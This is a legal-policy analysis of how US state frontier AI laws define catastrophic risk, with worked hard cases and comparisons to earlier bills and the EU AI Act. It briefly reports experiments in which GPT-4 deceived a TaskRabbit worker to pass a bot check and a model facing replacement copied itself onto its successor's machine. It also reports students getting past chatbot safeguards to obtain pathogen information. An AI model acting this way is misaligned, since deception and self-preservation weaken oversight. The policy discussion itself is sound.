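# How Frontier AI Laws Define Catastrophic Risk, and How Those Definitions Are Kept Up to Date

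## Frontier AI laws and the work their definitions do

Frontier AI laws impose safety and disclosure duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first such state law in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has not passed a comparable law. All three state laws require developers to publish how they assess and manage the most serious risks from their models and to report certain incidents to the state, and they prohibit misleading statements about those risks. The laws set almost no standard for how safe a model has to be, so their effect depends largely on a few defined terms, which determine who must disclose, which events they must report, and which dangers their documents must address. Because AI changes faster than statutes do, a definition that fits one year's models may fit the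 next generation badly.

### Frontier models and training compute

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models at a given time. Legislative staff gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), but newer models have since surpassed all four. A legal duty needs a clearer boundary, so the states' laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

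A model gains its abilities through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numerical parameters, known as weights, while processing text, images or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. By that rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months.

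The figure is the total number of operations used in training, not the number per second, although the Assembly committee's analysis at one point describes FLOP as operations "per second". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) or reinforcement learning (further training that rewards it for good answers).

Committee staff justified singling out the largest models by reasoning that progress in AI has come mostly from scaling, meaning more resources for training, so the models at the frontier are generally the ones that took the most computation. They cited projections that some models would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Size is also a rough proxy for money. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bills, argued in a California Legislature analysis of an earlier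 draft that companies above the threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The Legislature's findings adopted the same aim, to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies" (printed with the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law). The law firm note McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that 10^26 was already the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023.

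### From one vetoed bill to three state laws

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, reached the governor in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and it required much more of developers than current laws do. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones. A new Board of Frontier Models could have changed by regulation which models the bill covered.

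Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and two of his reasons have shaped later legislation. He argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller and specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, so a law aimed at size could give the public false confidence. He also argued that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which he took to mean basing it on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

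The worry about small models had some evidence behind it. In 2022 researchers took an AI system built to design new drugs and altered it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The Assembly committee later listed this experiment among the risks of frontier models, but no state's definition of a frontier model would cover such a specialised tool.

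On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The result was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency about risks and a system for reporting incidents. The group doubted that any single threshold would be enough to determine which models to cover, and it advised lawmakers to include ways to update the numbers and replace the metrics.

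Wiener drew on that report for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's 10^26 figure but dropped its shutdown requirement, release ban and audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces how the bill narrowed, partly through late amendments. During 2025, legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which only the Legislature can enact.

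It is slightly surprising that Newsom signed SB 53, given his message vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 is harder to keep up to date than SB 1047, which would have let a board change the threshold for which models are covered. It also doesn't resolve his objection about small models. The Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The most likely explanation is that SB 53 imposes much lighter duties. A badly drawn threshold does less damage when it determines who must publish a document than when it determines who may release a product. John Bailey makes a version of this case in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than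 prescriptive rules can. That seems right, but the value of a disclosure law still depends on how well it defines who must disclose, and about what.

Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York soon followed it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The original act defined "critical harm" with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and identified developers by their spending on compute. The amendments of March 2026 thoroughly replaced those terms with California's, as the comparison in Cooley's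 *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows.

Illinois enacted the third of these laws, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. Its definitions are so close to those in the other two laws that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three together as a de facto national standard.

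| State | Law | Signed | In force | Administering agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; published frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

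In each state the attorney general sues for the main civil penalties. New York's new AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November it had a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and had opened registration for large developers. Attorney General Letitia James had by then announced a dedicated enforcement unit, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

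### Harm, incident and scope

The key terms in these laws do three different jobs.

A harm definition names the outcome the law is concerned with. In these laws it is "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists. An incident definition names the events a developer must report to the state. The laws call these "critical safety incidents", and they include an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Scope definitions determine who has duties under the law. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than a specified amount of compute, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above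 $500 million in the preceding year.

A company with $200 million in revenue and a single model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train is a frontier developer under California's act, but not a large one. It must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a risk framework. If the Legislature raised the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, the company would have no duties under the act. Cutting the revenue threshold to $100 million would instead subject it to every duty in the act. Lowering the casualty figure in the definition of "catastrophic risk" from 50 to ten would not change the company's status, but it would make more kinds of harm reportable and bring more of the company's public claims about safety under the ban on misleading statements.

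The definitions also depend on one another. "Catastrophic risk" in the main part of SB 53 covers only risks from a frontier model, so changing the compute threshold for frontier models changes which dangers count as catastrophic as well as which companies have duties. The definitions of two of the four kinds of critical safety incident also refer to catastrophic risk.

### What depends on "catastrophic risk"

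Five duties in SB 53 take their content from the harm definition.

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the statute defines as its protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The framework covers ten topics, among them how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses its own thresholds. A danger outside the definition need not appear in the document at all.
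- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far third parties took part.
- A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. The default interval is three months, though the developer may set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential. The Assembly committee thought them particularly important because the worst risks may emerge well before a model's release.
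- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.
- A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The same protection covers reports that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

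Illinois has a comparable set of duties. New York has the first four, but its amendments deleted the whistleblower section of the original act.

California's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for this violation. Large developers can also be fined for failing to follow their own frameworks. This gives the harm definition considerable practical force, because once a company has included a danger in its framework as the definition requires, its promises about that danger are enforceable.

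Legislators who amended the definition in SB 53's main chapter would have to amend the whistleblower rules separately if they wanted the change to apply there too. Those rules are in the Labor Code, California's employment statute, and have their own definition of "catastrophic risk", which uses "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore claim protection for a warning about one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's framework need not mention that model. Amending the main definition could also limit what cities and counties can regulate. SB 53 overrides local rules, adopted since the start of 2025, that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If the Legislature widened the term to include a new kind of harm, it would add to developers' duties and also stop local governments from specifically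 regulating how those developers manage that harm.

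## What "catastrophic risk" means in the state statutes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence, followed by several exclusions. The definition breaks down into seven conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
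3. That activity "will materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm is large enough: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property worth over $1 billion damaged or lost.
5. The harm arises from "a single incident".
6. In that incident a frontier model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.
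7. No exclusion applies. The exclusions cover publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in the value of equity.

Suppose someone with no laboratory training uses a frontier model's expert-level advice to make a pathogen, then releases it at an airport, killing 200 people. If the danger was foreseeable and material beforehand, it was a catastrophic risk. This is true even though a human directed every step, because the condition about human oversight applies only to cyberattacks and the listed crimes, not to weapons.

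### Both a large harm and a listed kind of conduct

In outline, a risk must meet at least one condition from each of two sets to fit the definition. The first set is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property loss. The second is weapons assistance, an unsupervised attack or crime, or evasion of control.

The statute requires both the specified casualties or damage and one of the listed kinds of conduct, but several published summaries treat these as alternatives. The Future of Privacy Forum and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* both list four alternatives: the casualty and damage figures, and each of the three kinds of conduct. On that reading, the risk of a model escaping a test environment for an hour and harming nobody would be catastrophic, because the model would have evaded its developer's control. So would the risk of a model's faulty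 engineering advice bringing down a bridge with 60 people on it. Neither is a catastrophic risk under the statute, because the escape harms nobody and giving faulty engineering advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct.

Other summaries make different mistakes. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, published on the news site CalMatters while SB 53 was still a bill, gives the casualty and damage figures but omits the kinds of conduct. The law firm Goodwin (2025) introduces the conduct with "scenarios such as", which suggests that a court could add to the list, although it is closed. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds a requirement to the evasion clause that the evasion demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Those words belong to the separate definition of a critical safety incident, and including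 them here would make the definition of catastrophic risk circular. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* and the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* get the structure right, although the newsletter uses "result in" to link the model's development or use to the harm, which is a stricter causal test than the statutory one.

One could argue against the cumulative reading on grammatical grounds. The words "arising from a single incident" come directly after "property", and courts sometimes apply a qualifying phrase only to the words nearest to it. If a court did so here, the list of conduct would limit property losses but not deaths, and any foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths would count. This argument seems unlikely to succeed because the list includes murder and assault, which harm people and not property, so legislators must have meant it to apply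 to deaths. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also read it that way. After setting out both kinds of harm, the committee explained that such harm "must arise from a single incident" involving the listed conduct.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. The thresholds, conduct and exclusions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's, apart from numbering and how figures are written. Davis Wright Tremaine also calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to the other two.

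| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition, with three exclusions | § 22757.11(c) | § 1420(3) | Section 5 |
| Property may be tangible or intangible | § 22757.11(l) | § 1420(13) | Section 5 |
| Loss of equity value does not count | § 22757.16 | § 1423 | Section 25(c) |

The same words may still have slightly different effects, because the definition uses the names of crimes, which states define differently. Assault in California is an attempt to injure someone. In Illinois it is conduct that makes someone reasonably fear being struck, and in New York it generally requires an actual injury. None of the three definitions of catastrophic risk specifies which jurisdiction's criminal law applies. This will rarely matter for harms as large as those the laws address, but courts in the three states might not always agree.

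### No probability for "material"

Legislators did not define "foreseeable" or "material", and they gave no probability at which a risk becomes material. This is probably the largest gap in the definition, since almost any powerful model poses some chance of disaster.

Suppose a developer identifies two dangers from a new model. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will help someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people, and a 1-in-10 chance that it will carry out an unsupervised cyberattack on a hospital network, killing 60. Both dangers exceed the casualty threshold and involve listed conduct, so whether each counts as a catastrophic risk depends on what "material" means. The pathogen causes more expected deaths (0.001 × 10,000 = 10, compared with 0.1 × 60 = 6), but the cyberattack is a hundred times more likely. If "material" means reasonably likely, with a cut-off at 1%, say, only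 the cyberattack qualifies. If it means serious enough to affect a sensible person's decisions, both probably qualify, the pathogen more clearly.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case about what companies must tell investors. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. That approach makes sense for catastrophes too, because a test based only on probability would leave out many of the worst ones. However, the state laws don't require courts to adopt it, and balancing the two factors doesn't produce a numerical threshold.

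The definition also doesn't depend on expected deaths. A 9-in-10 chance of killing exactly 50 people has an expected toll of 45, several times that of either danger above, but it falls outside the definition because the threshold is more than 50 people.

The definition also doesn't specify the period over which to measure the risk. A chance of 1 in 1,000 each year is roughly 1 in 100 over ten years. It also doesn't specify whether to measure the risk before or after the developer's safeguards. The rules for frontier AI frameworks partly address this, because they require a company to describe how it identifies capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and only then how it mitigates them, which suggests starting with what the model can do without safeguards. The ban on misleading statements has no such wording. If a company announces that "our model poses no catastrophic risk", it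 might mean that the model cannot help with a weapon or that its safeguards have cut the chance of a disaster to 1 in 1,000, and a reader could not tell which.

Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly set a lower bar by defining "critical risk" with the phrase "foreseeable and non-trivial", which would have made it harder to dismiss a small chance of a very large harm. Writing a figure such as 1 in 1,000 into the statute would be of limited help, because nobody can currently estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic precisely enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 5,000. In practice, each developer judges for itself what is material, and a court would review that judgement only if the attorney general or a whistleblower brought a case.

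### Contribution, harm and the single incident

"Materially contribute" is a looser test than "cause". The developer's activity must contribute significantly to the harm, but other people's choices can contribute too, so a terrorist's decision to release a pathogen does not take the risk outside the definition. Under New York's act, a large frontier developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm.

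The four activities in the definition cover most of a model's life. "Development" includes training and testing. "Storage" matters because a thief could copy poorly protected weights and misuse them. "Use" includes the company's own use of the model before any release. "Deployment" means making the model available to third parties, so the definition also covers misuse by customers.

On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries add together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. A draft of SB 53 set a higher threshold of more than 100 deaths, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. None of the laws defines "serious injury", so it is unclear whether severe psychological harm qualifies. The text of SB 53 gives some support for including it, because legislators wrote "bodily injury" and "serious physical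 injury" elsewhere in the law, so they knew how to limit a provision to physical harm and did not do so here.

Property can be intangible, so it presumably includes data, software and money in a bank account. It is less clear whether lost income counts as property damage. If a cyberattack shuts down a factory for a month, the owner loses revenue but still has the factory. Because much of the cost of a large cyberattack is lost income, an attack reported as a billion-dollar disaster could cause well under $1 billion in property damage.

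The laws also do not define "single incident". The release of a pathogen is presumably one incident even if the resulting deaths take months. Counting incidents is much harder when copies of one model do similar things to thousands of people.

### Why these three kinds of conduct

The choice of conduct rests on marginal risk, the danger a technology adds beyond what earlier technologies already allowed. California's Working Group advised policymakers to ask whether foundation models create greater risks than those society is used to from tools such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied that test to SB 53 and concluded that each listed kind of conduct would previously have required expert-level knowledge.

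Its main comparison was between a search engine, which might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, and a frontier model, which can bring that information together and guide the user through making a previously unknown pathogen. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training questioned several chatbots. Within an hour they had got round the safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for making them, and DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. The exercise is suggestive, but it had no comparison group using only search engines, so it could not measure how much risk the chatbots added, and nobody tested whether the students could have made anything. By June 2025, the Working Group had found that evidence of weapons risks from novices, and of loss of control, had grown since its March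 draft, as quoted in a California State Senate press release.

The committee's reasoning about cyberattacks does not quite match the statute. It pointed out that a large attack once required a skilled computer scientist, and that a frontier model can write the malicious code and can also find weaknesses to exploit by itself. But writing code for a criminal is assisting a human, and the definition covers cyberattacks only when no human is meaningfully supervising the model. If the test is marginal risk, attacks by unskilled criminals who use a model to do expert work seem to belong in the definition too.

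Marginal risk explains why the oversight condition applies to theft, extortion, assault and murder. People have long used computers to steal, but software that could plan and carry out a theft unprompted is new. Evasion of control is different, since no expert with a search engine could have produced it. For this risk, the committee relied on experiments. In one, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would help it past a test designed to block bots. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer intended for its successor. The committee acknowledged that researchers had seen these behaviours only in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the danger.

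Once conduct is on the list, developers do not have to show that the model made a particular harm more likely than older technology would have. An unsupervised cyberattack counts even if a human gang could have done the same damage. The definition compares AI with the alternatives case by case only in its exclusion for public information.

### What the exclusions remove

A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information a frontier model outputs that is also publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source. That source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model's answers by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. The word "form" matters because the facts behind a dangerous protocol may be scattered across dozens of scientific papers. If a model assembles them into one set of instructions, the result arguably has no public equivalent.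 The argument is stronger when a model diagnoses why a user's own experiment failed, since nobody will have published that diagnosis.

This exclusion could grow over time in ways legislators may not have intended. If someone posts instructions that a model gave on an ordinary website, those instructions become publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion, read literally, would then cover the next model that gives the same instructions.

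The exclusion for lawful federal activity has drawn the sharpest criticism. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that testing atomic bombs in Nevada was lawful and still killed people and damaged their health. She argues that employees should be able to warn about such dangers. States have little constitutional power to regulate the federal government, which is probably why the exclusion exists. But protecting private-company employees who speak up about federal projects would intrude much less, and the drafters could have treated it separately. The exclusion does not extend to state or foreign governments, or to federal activity that breaks the law.

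The exclusion for harm caused "in combination with other software" adds little, since it applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and such a risk would fail the main test anyway. It is probably there to reassure developers that they are not answerable for everything a larger system does just because it includes their model.

The equity exclusion has more effect. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment and cuts the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts as a loss under the definition.

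### Hard cases

The definition concerns risks, not events, so the question in each case below is whether a foreseeable and material chance of the event would be a catastrophic risk. In each case, we assume that a frontier model contributed materially to the harm.

A criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The gang chooses the targets, approves each intrusion and runs the negotiations, and the victims lose $3 billion. Even if the whole sum is property loss, the attack is outside the definition because the gang's involvement means there was meaningful human oversight. The gang may have tricked the model into ignoring its developer's safeguards, but the statute refers to the model evading its developer's control, not a user doing so. If the gang had instead given the model a list of companies and left it alone for a week, the same losses would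 probably fall within the definition. The gap is smaller in practice, because a model that can help with the supervised attack may well be capable of the unsupervised one, and the developer would have to consider that risk. But the developer could leave safeguards aimed only at human hackers out of its framework.

Next, suppose an unsupervised model deceives 10,000 people into handing over $200,000 each. The total is $2 billion, and taking money by deception is theft by false pretense, so both the harm and the conduct fit the definition. But the harm must come from "a single incident", and each fraud on its own causes only one five-thousandth of the threshold damage. Frauds committed months apart by different methods fall outside the definition. A coordinated campaign over one weekend, started by one instruction, is less clear, and an attorney general could reasonably describe it as a single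 incident with 10,000 victims. California's attorney general would have some extra support, because SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

If a model running a chemical plant's control system misreads a sensor and opens the wrong valve, killing 80 people, the state statutes do not cover it. The deaths come from one incident and number well above 50, but the model has done none of the things on the list. A valve error is not a weapon or a cyberattack. It is not murder either, because murder requires malice. A human operator who made the same honest mistake would be guilty of manslaughter at most, which is not on the list. The model also has not evaded control, since it was doing the job its operators gave it, though badly. The statutes would cover the deaths if the model had kept the valve open by blocking the operators' attempts to shut it down.

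A chatbot linked to 60 deaths over a year is an easier case. In separate conversations, it encourages some users to harm themselves and gives others dangerous medical advice. These deaths fall outside the definition because they do not arise from a single incident. A lawyer might argue that the single incident was a faulty software update that affected every conversation. Even then, giving harmful advice is not among the listed kinds of conduct unless it amounts to murder or another named crime.

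A fall in a cryptocurrency's price is the hardest case to classify, because the answer depends on the cause. If investors panicked after a model published a gloomy forecast, the fall is outside the definition whatever its size, since forecasting is not listed conduct. The answer is less clear if a model, acting unsupervised, launches a cyberattack on the currency's network that cuts the total value of its coins by $5 billion without taking any. The conduct fits, and the equity exclusion probably doesn't apply, because most cryptocurrencies are not shares in a company. But it is unclear whether a fall in value is "damage to, or loss of, property" when every owner still has the same coins. The equity exclusion can support either reading. Legislators might have added it because lost value would otherwise count, or to confirm that lost value never counts. The committee said the amendment "clarifies"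 the point, which slightly favours the second reading. On balance, this case is probably outside the definition too, but it would be inside if the model had stolen more than $1 billion worth of coins.

### Is the list too narrow?

The committee's own analysis contains much of the argument for a longer list. The committee divided risks, as the International AI Safety Report does, into malicious use, malfunctions, and society-wide effects of relying on AI. It then discussed mass persuasion and propaganda, hospitals and banks failing together because they depend on the same flawed model, and powerful people using AI to suppress dissent. The definition covers some kinds of malicious use and one malfunction, loss of control, but it covers society-wide effects only when they involve listed conduct.

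Critics also think the thresholds are too high. Luskin calls the standard of 50 casualties or $1 billion arbitrary and hard to prove, and asks whether it would cover human error or vulnerabilities in a model's design. The plant accident suggests that it would only where the error or flaw leads to listed conduct. Her worry about proof is somewhat overstated, since a whistleblower under SB 53 needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is a danger from a catastrophic risk, not proof. Even so, it is unreasonable to make an employee decide whether a danger could kill 45 people or 55 before knowing whether the law protects a warning.

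Wharton reports that industry groups made the opposite complaint, that the definition is too broad. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked legislators for a bright line in the whistleblower rules, arguing that "catastrophic risk" and the terms around it were too subjective. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours the law as a whole because it builds rules around demonstrated risks and leaves room for experiment. A short list gives developers a definite set of dangers to assess. It does not legalise anything else, because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so the chatbot's developer and the plant's owner could still face lawsuits over the deaths.

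A narrow definition can still be vague, which weakens the clarity argument for keeping this one narrow. The terms "material", "expert-level", "meaningful" and "single incident" all narrow the definition, and they cause most of the uncertainty here. Covering every cyberattack that destroys more than $1 billion in property would make the definition broader and clearer, because nobody would have to decide how closely the attackers supervised the model. It would also add fairly little work for developers, since they already have to assess the same models for unsupervised attacks.

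A better argument for a short list is that developers should have to report only on dangers they can assess. This does not justify leaving out cyberattacks carried out under human supervision, and it does not obviously justify leaving out fatal accidents in systems a developer helped design. The argument is much more persuasive for propaganda or job losses, because those harms depend on the choices of millions of people and a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage would be hard to apply to them.

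## Other legal definitions of catastrophe from AI

Lawmakers in the US and abroad have fairly similar views on what to require of frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills with international rules and found the same measures recurring, including published safety frameworks and risk assessments. Lawmakers agree much less about which harms those documents should address.

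A law can define catastrophic harm in four basic ways. It can set a threshold for damage (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured), list the causes (a cyberattack), name a model capability (giving expert help with a weapon), or describe the effects broadly (damage to public health). The enacted state laws combine a threshold with a list of causes. Most other American definitions do too, but with different thresholds and causes.

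### Earlier definitions in California and New York

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) gives four forms of it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
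- the same level of harm from a model that autonomously does what would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity"

The bill did not set a number for "mass casualties". Its cyberattack category had no condition about human oversight, so it covered criminals who used a model as a tool. That category also added up damage across "multiple related incidents". The last category might have covered cases that SB 53 misses, such as the chemical plant accident with 80 deaths, but developers could not have known in advance which unlisted dangers a court would find comparable to the listed ones.

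By July 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to involve a "dangerous capability", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as a model's capacity to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct or assist in a cyberattack; commit theft, extortion or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention; or evade control. Basing a definition on capabilities has a practical advantage, because a developer can test for them before release.

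New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be one of the same types of weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Crimes that require only recklessness or gross negligence counted. The plant accident could have qualified if it had caused 20 more casualties and a human operator making the same mistake would have been reckless. When legislators adopted California's definition in March 2026, they lowered the casualty threshold but dropped manslaughter and most other crimes of carelessness.

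### From 100 people to 50

Between July and September 2025, California legislators cut SB 53's casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50 and left the $1 billion damage threshold unchanged. The lower casualty threshold widened the definition of catastrophic risk, but most of their other changes narrowed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including through tighter definitions and new exemptions. They moved the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and removed assistance with cyberattacks from the list. They also shortened "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to "single incident".

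The final definition seems narrower than July's, even though its casualty threshold is lower. The lower threshold adds only events with 51 to 100 casualties and no more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the deletions removed some kinds of event whatever their size. The enacted law doesn't cover the ransomware gang that costs its victims $3 billion, which the July draft would probably have covered because the model assisted in a cyberattack. It also doesn't cover a months-long fraud campaign by an unsupervised model, which the July draft would have covered as a "scheme".

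None of these figures seems to have a published derivation. The move from 100 to 50 cannot have been a concession to opponents, since a lower threshold gives them less of what they wanted.

If the two halves of the threshold are treated as equivalent, July's figures of 100 casualties and $1 billion value each casualty at $10 million. That is fairly close to the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2024 as the value of preventing one death. The enacted figure of 50 casualties raises the implied value to $20 million, which looks high given that the threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths. July's figures might therefore have come from such a calculation, but the enacted ones probably did not. Negotiation and a preference for round numbers seem likelier explanations.

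The dollar threshold will also become easier to reach, because the state laws do not adjust it for inflation. At 3% a year, $1 billion in 2036 will be worth about $740 million in 2026 dollars.

### Europe's "systemic risk" and the 2022 federal act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) without a casualty figure. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The effects must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model.

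The term "systemic risk" also helps determine which models the EU AI Act's strictest rules cover. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act calls frontier models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". California defines the harm and the models separately.

"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so this part of the definition keeps up with the frontier without being amended. But suppose one of the most advanced models of 2026 can help someone make a pathogen. By 2029 that model may be far behind the frontier, and the danger would arguably no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

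Such a broad definition gives developers little idea of what to test for. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, addresses this by naming four risks that signatories must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The first three resemble the conduct listed in the state laws. None of the American definitions lists the fourth, which is the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four.

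At the other extreme, the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress passed it as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The definition includes no figures or list of causes. The high bar makes sense because the act gives duties to the federal government, not to companies. It requires officials to assess the worst dangers, including those from emerging technologies, and to plan for them. The same bar would be of little use in a law requiring developers to publish information, because the duty would arise only once civilisation was under threat.

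### The federal bills and the state laws they would override

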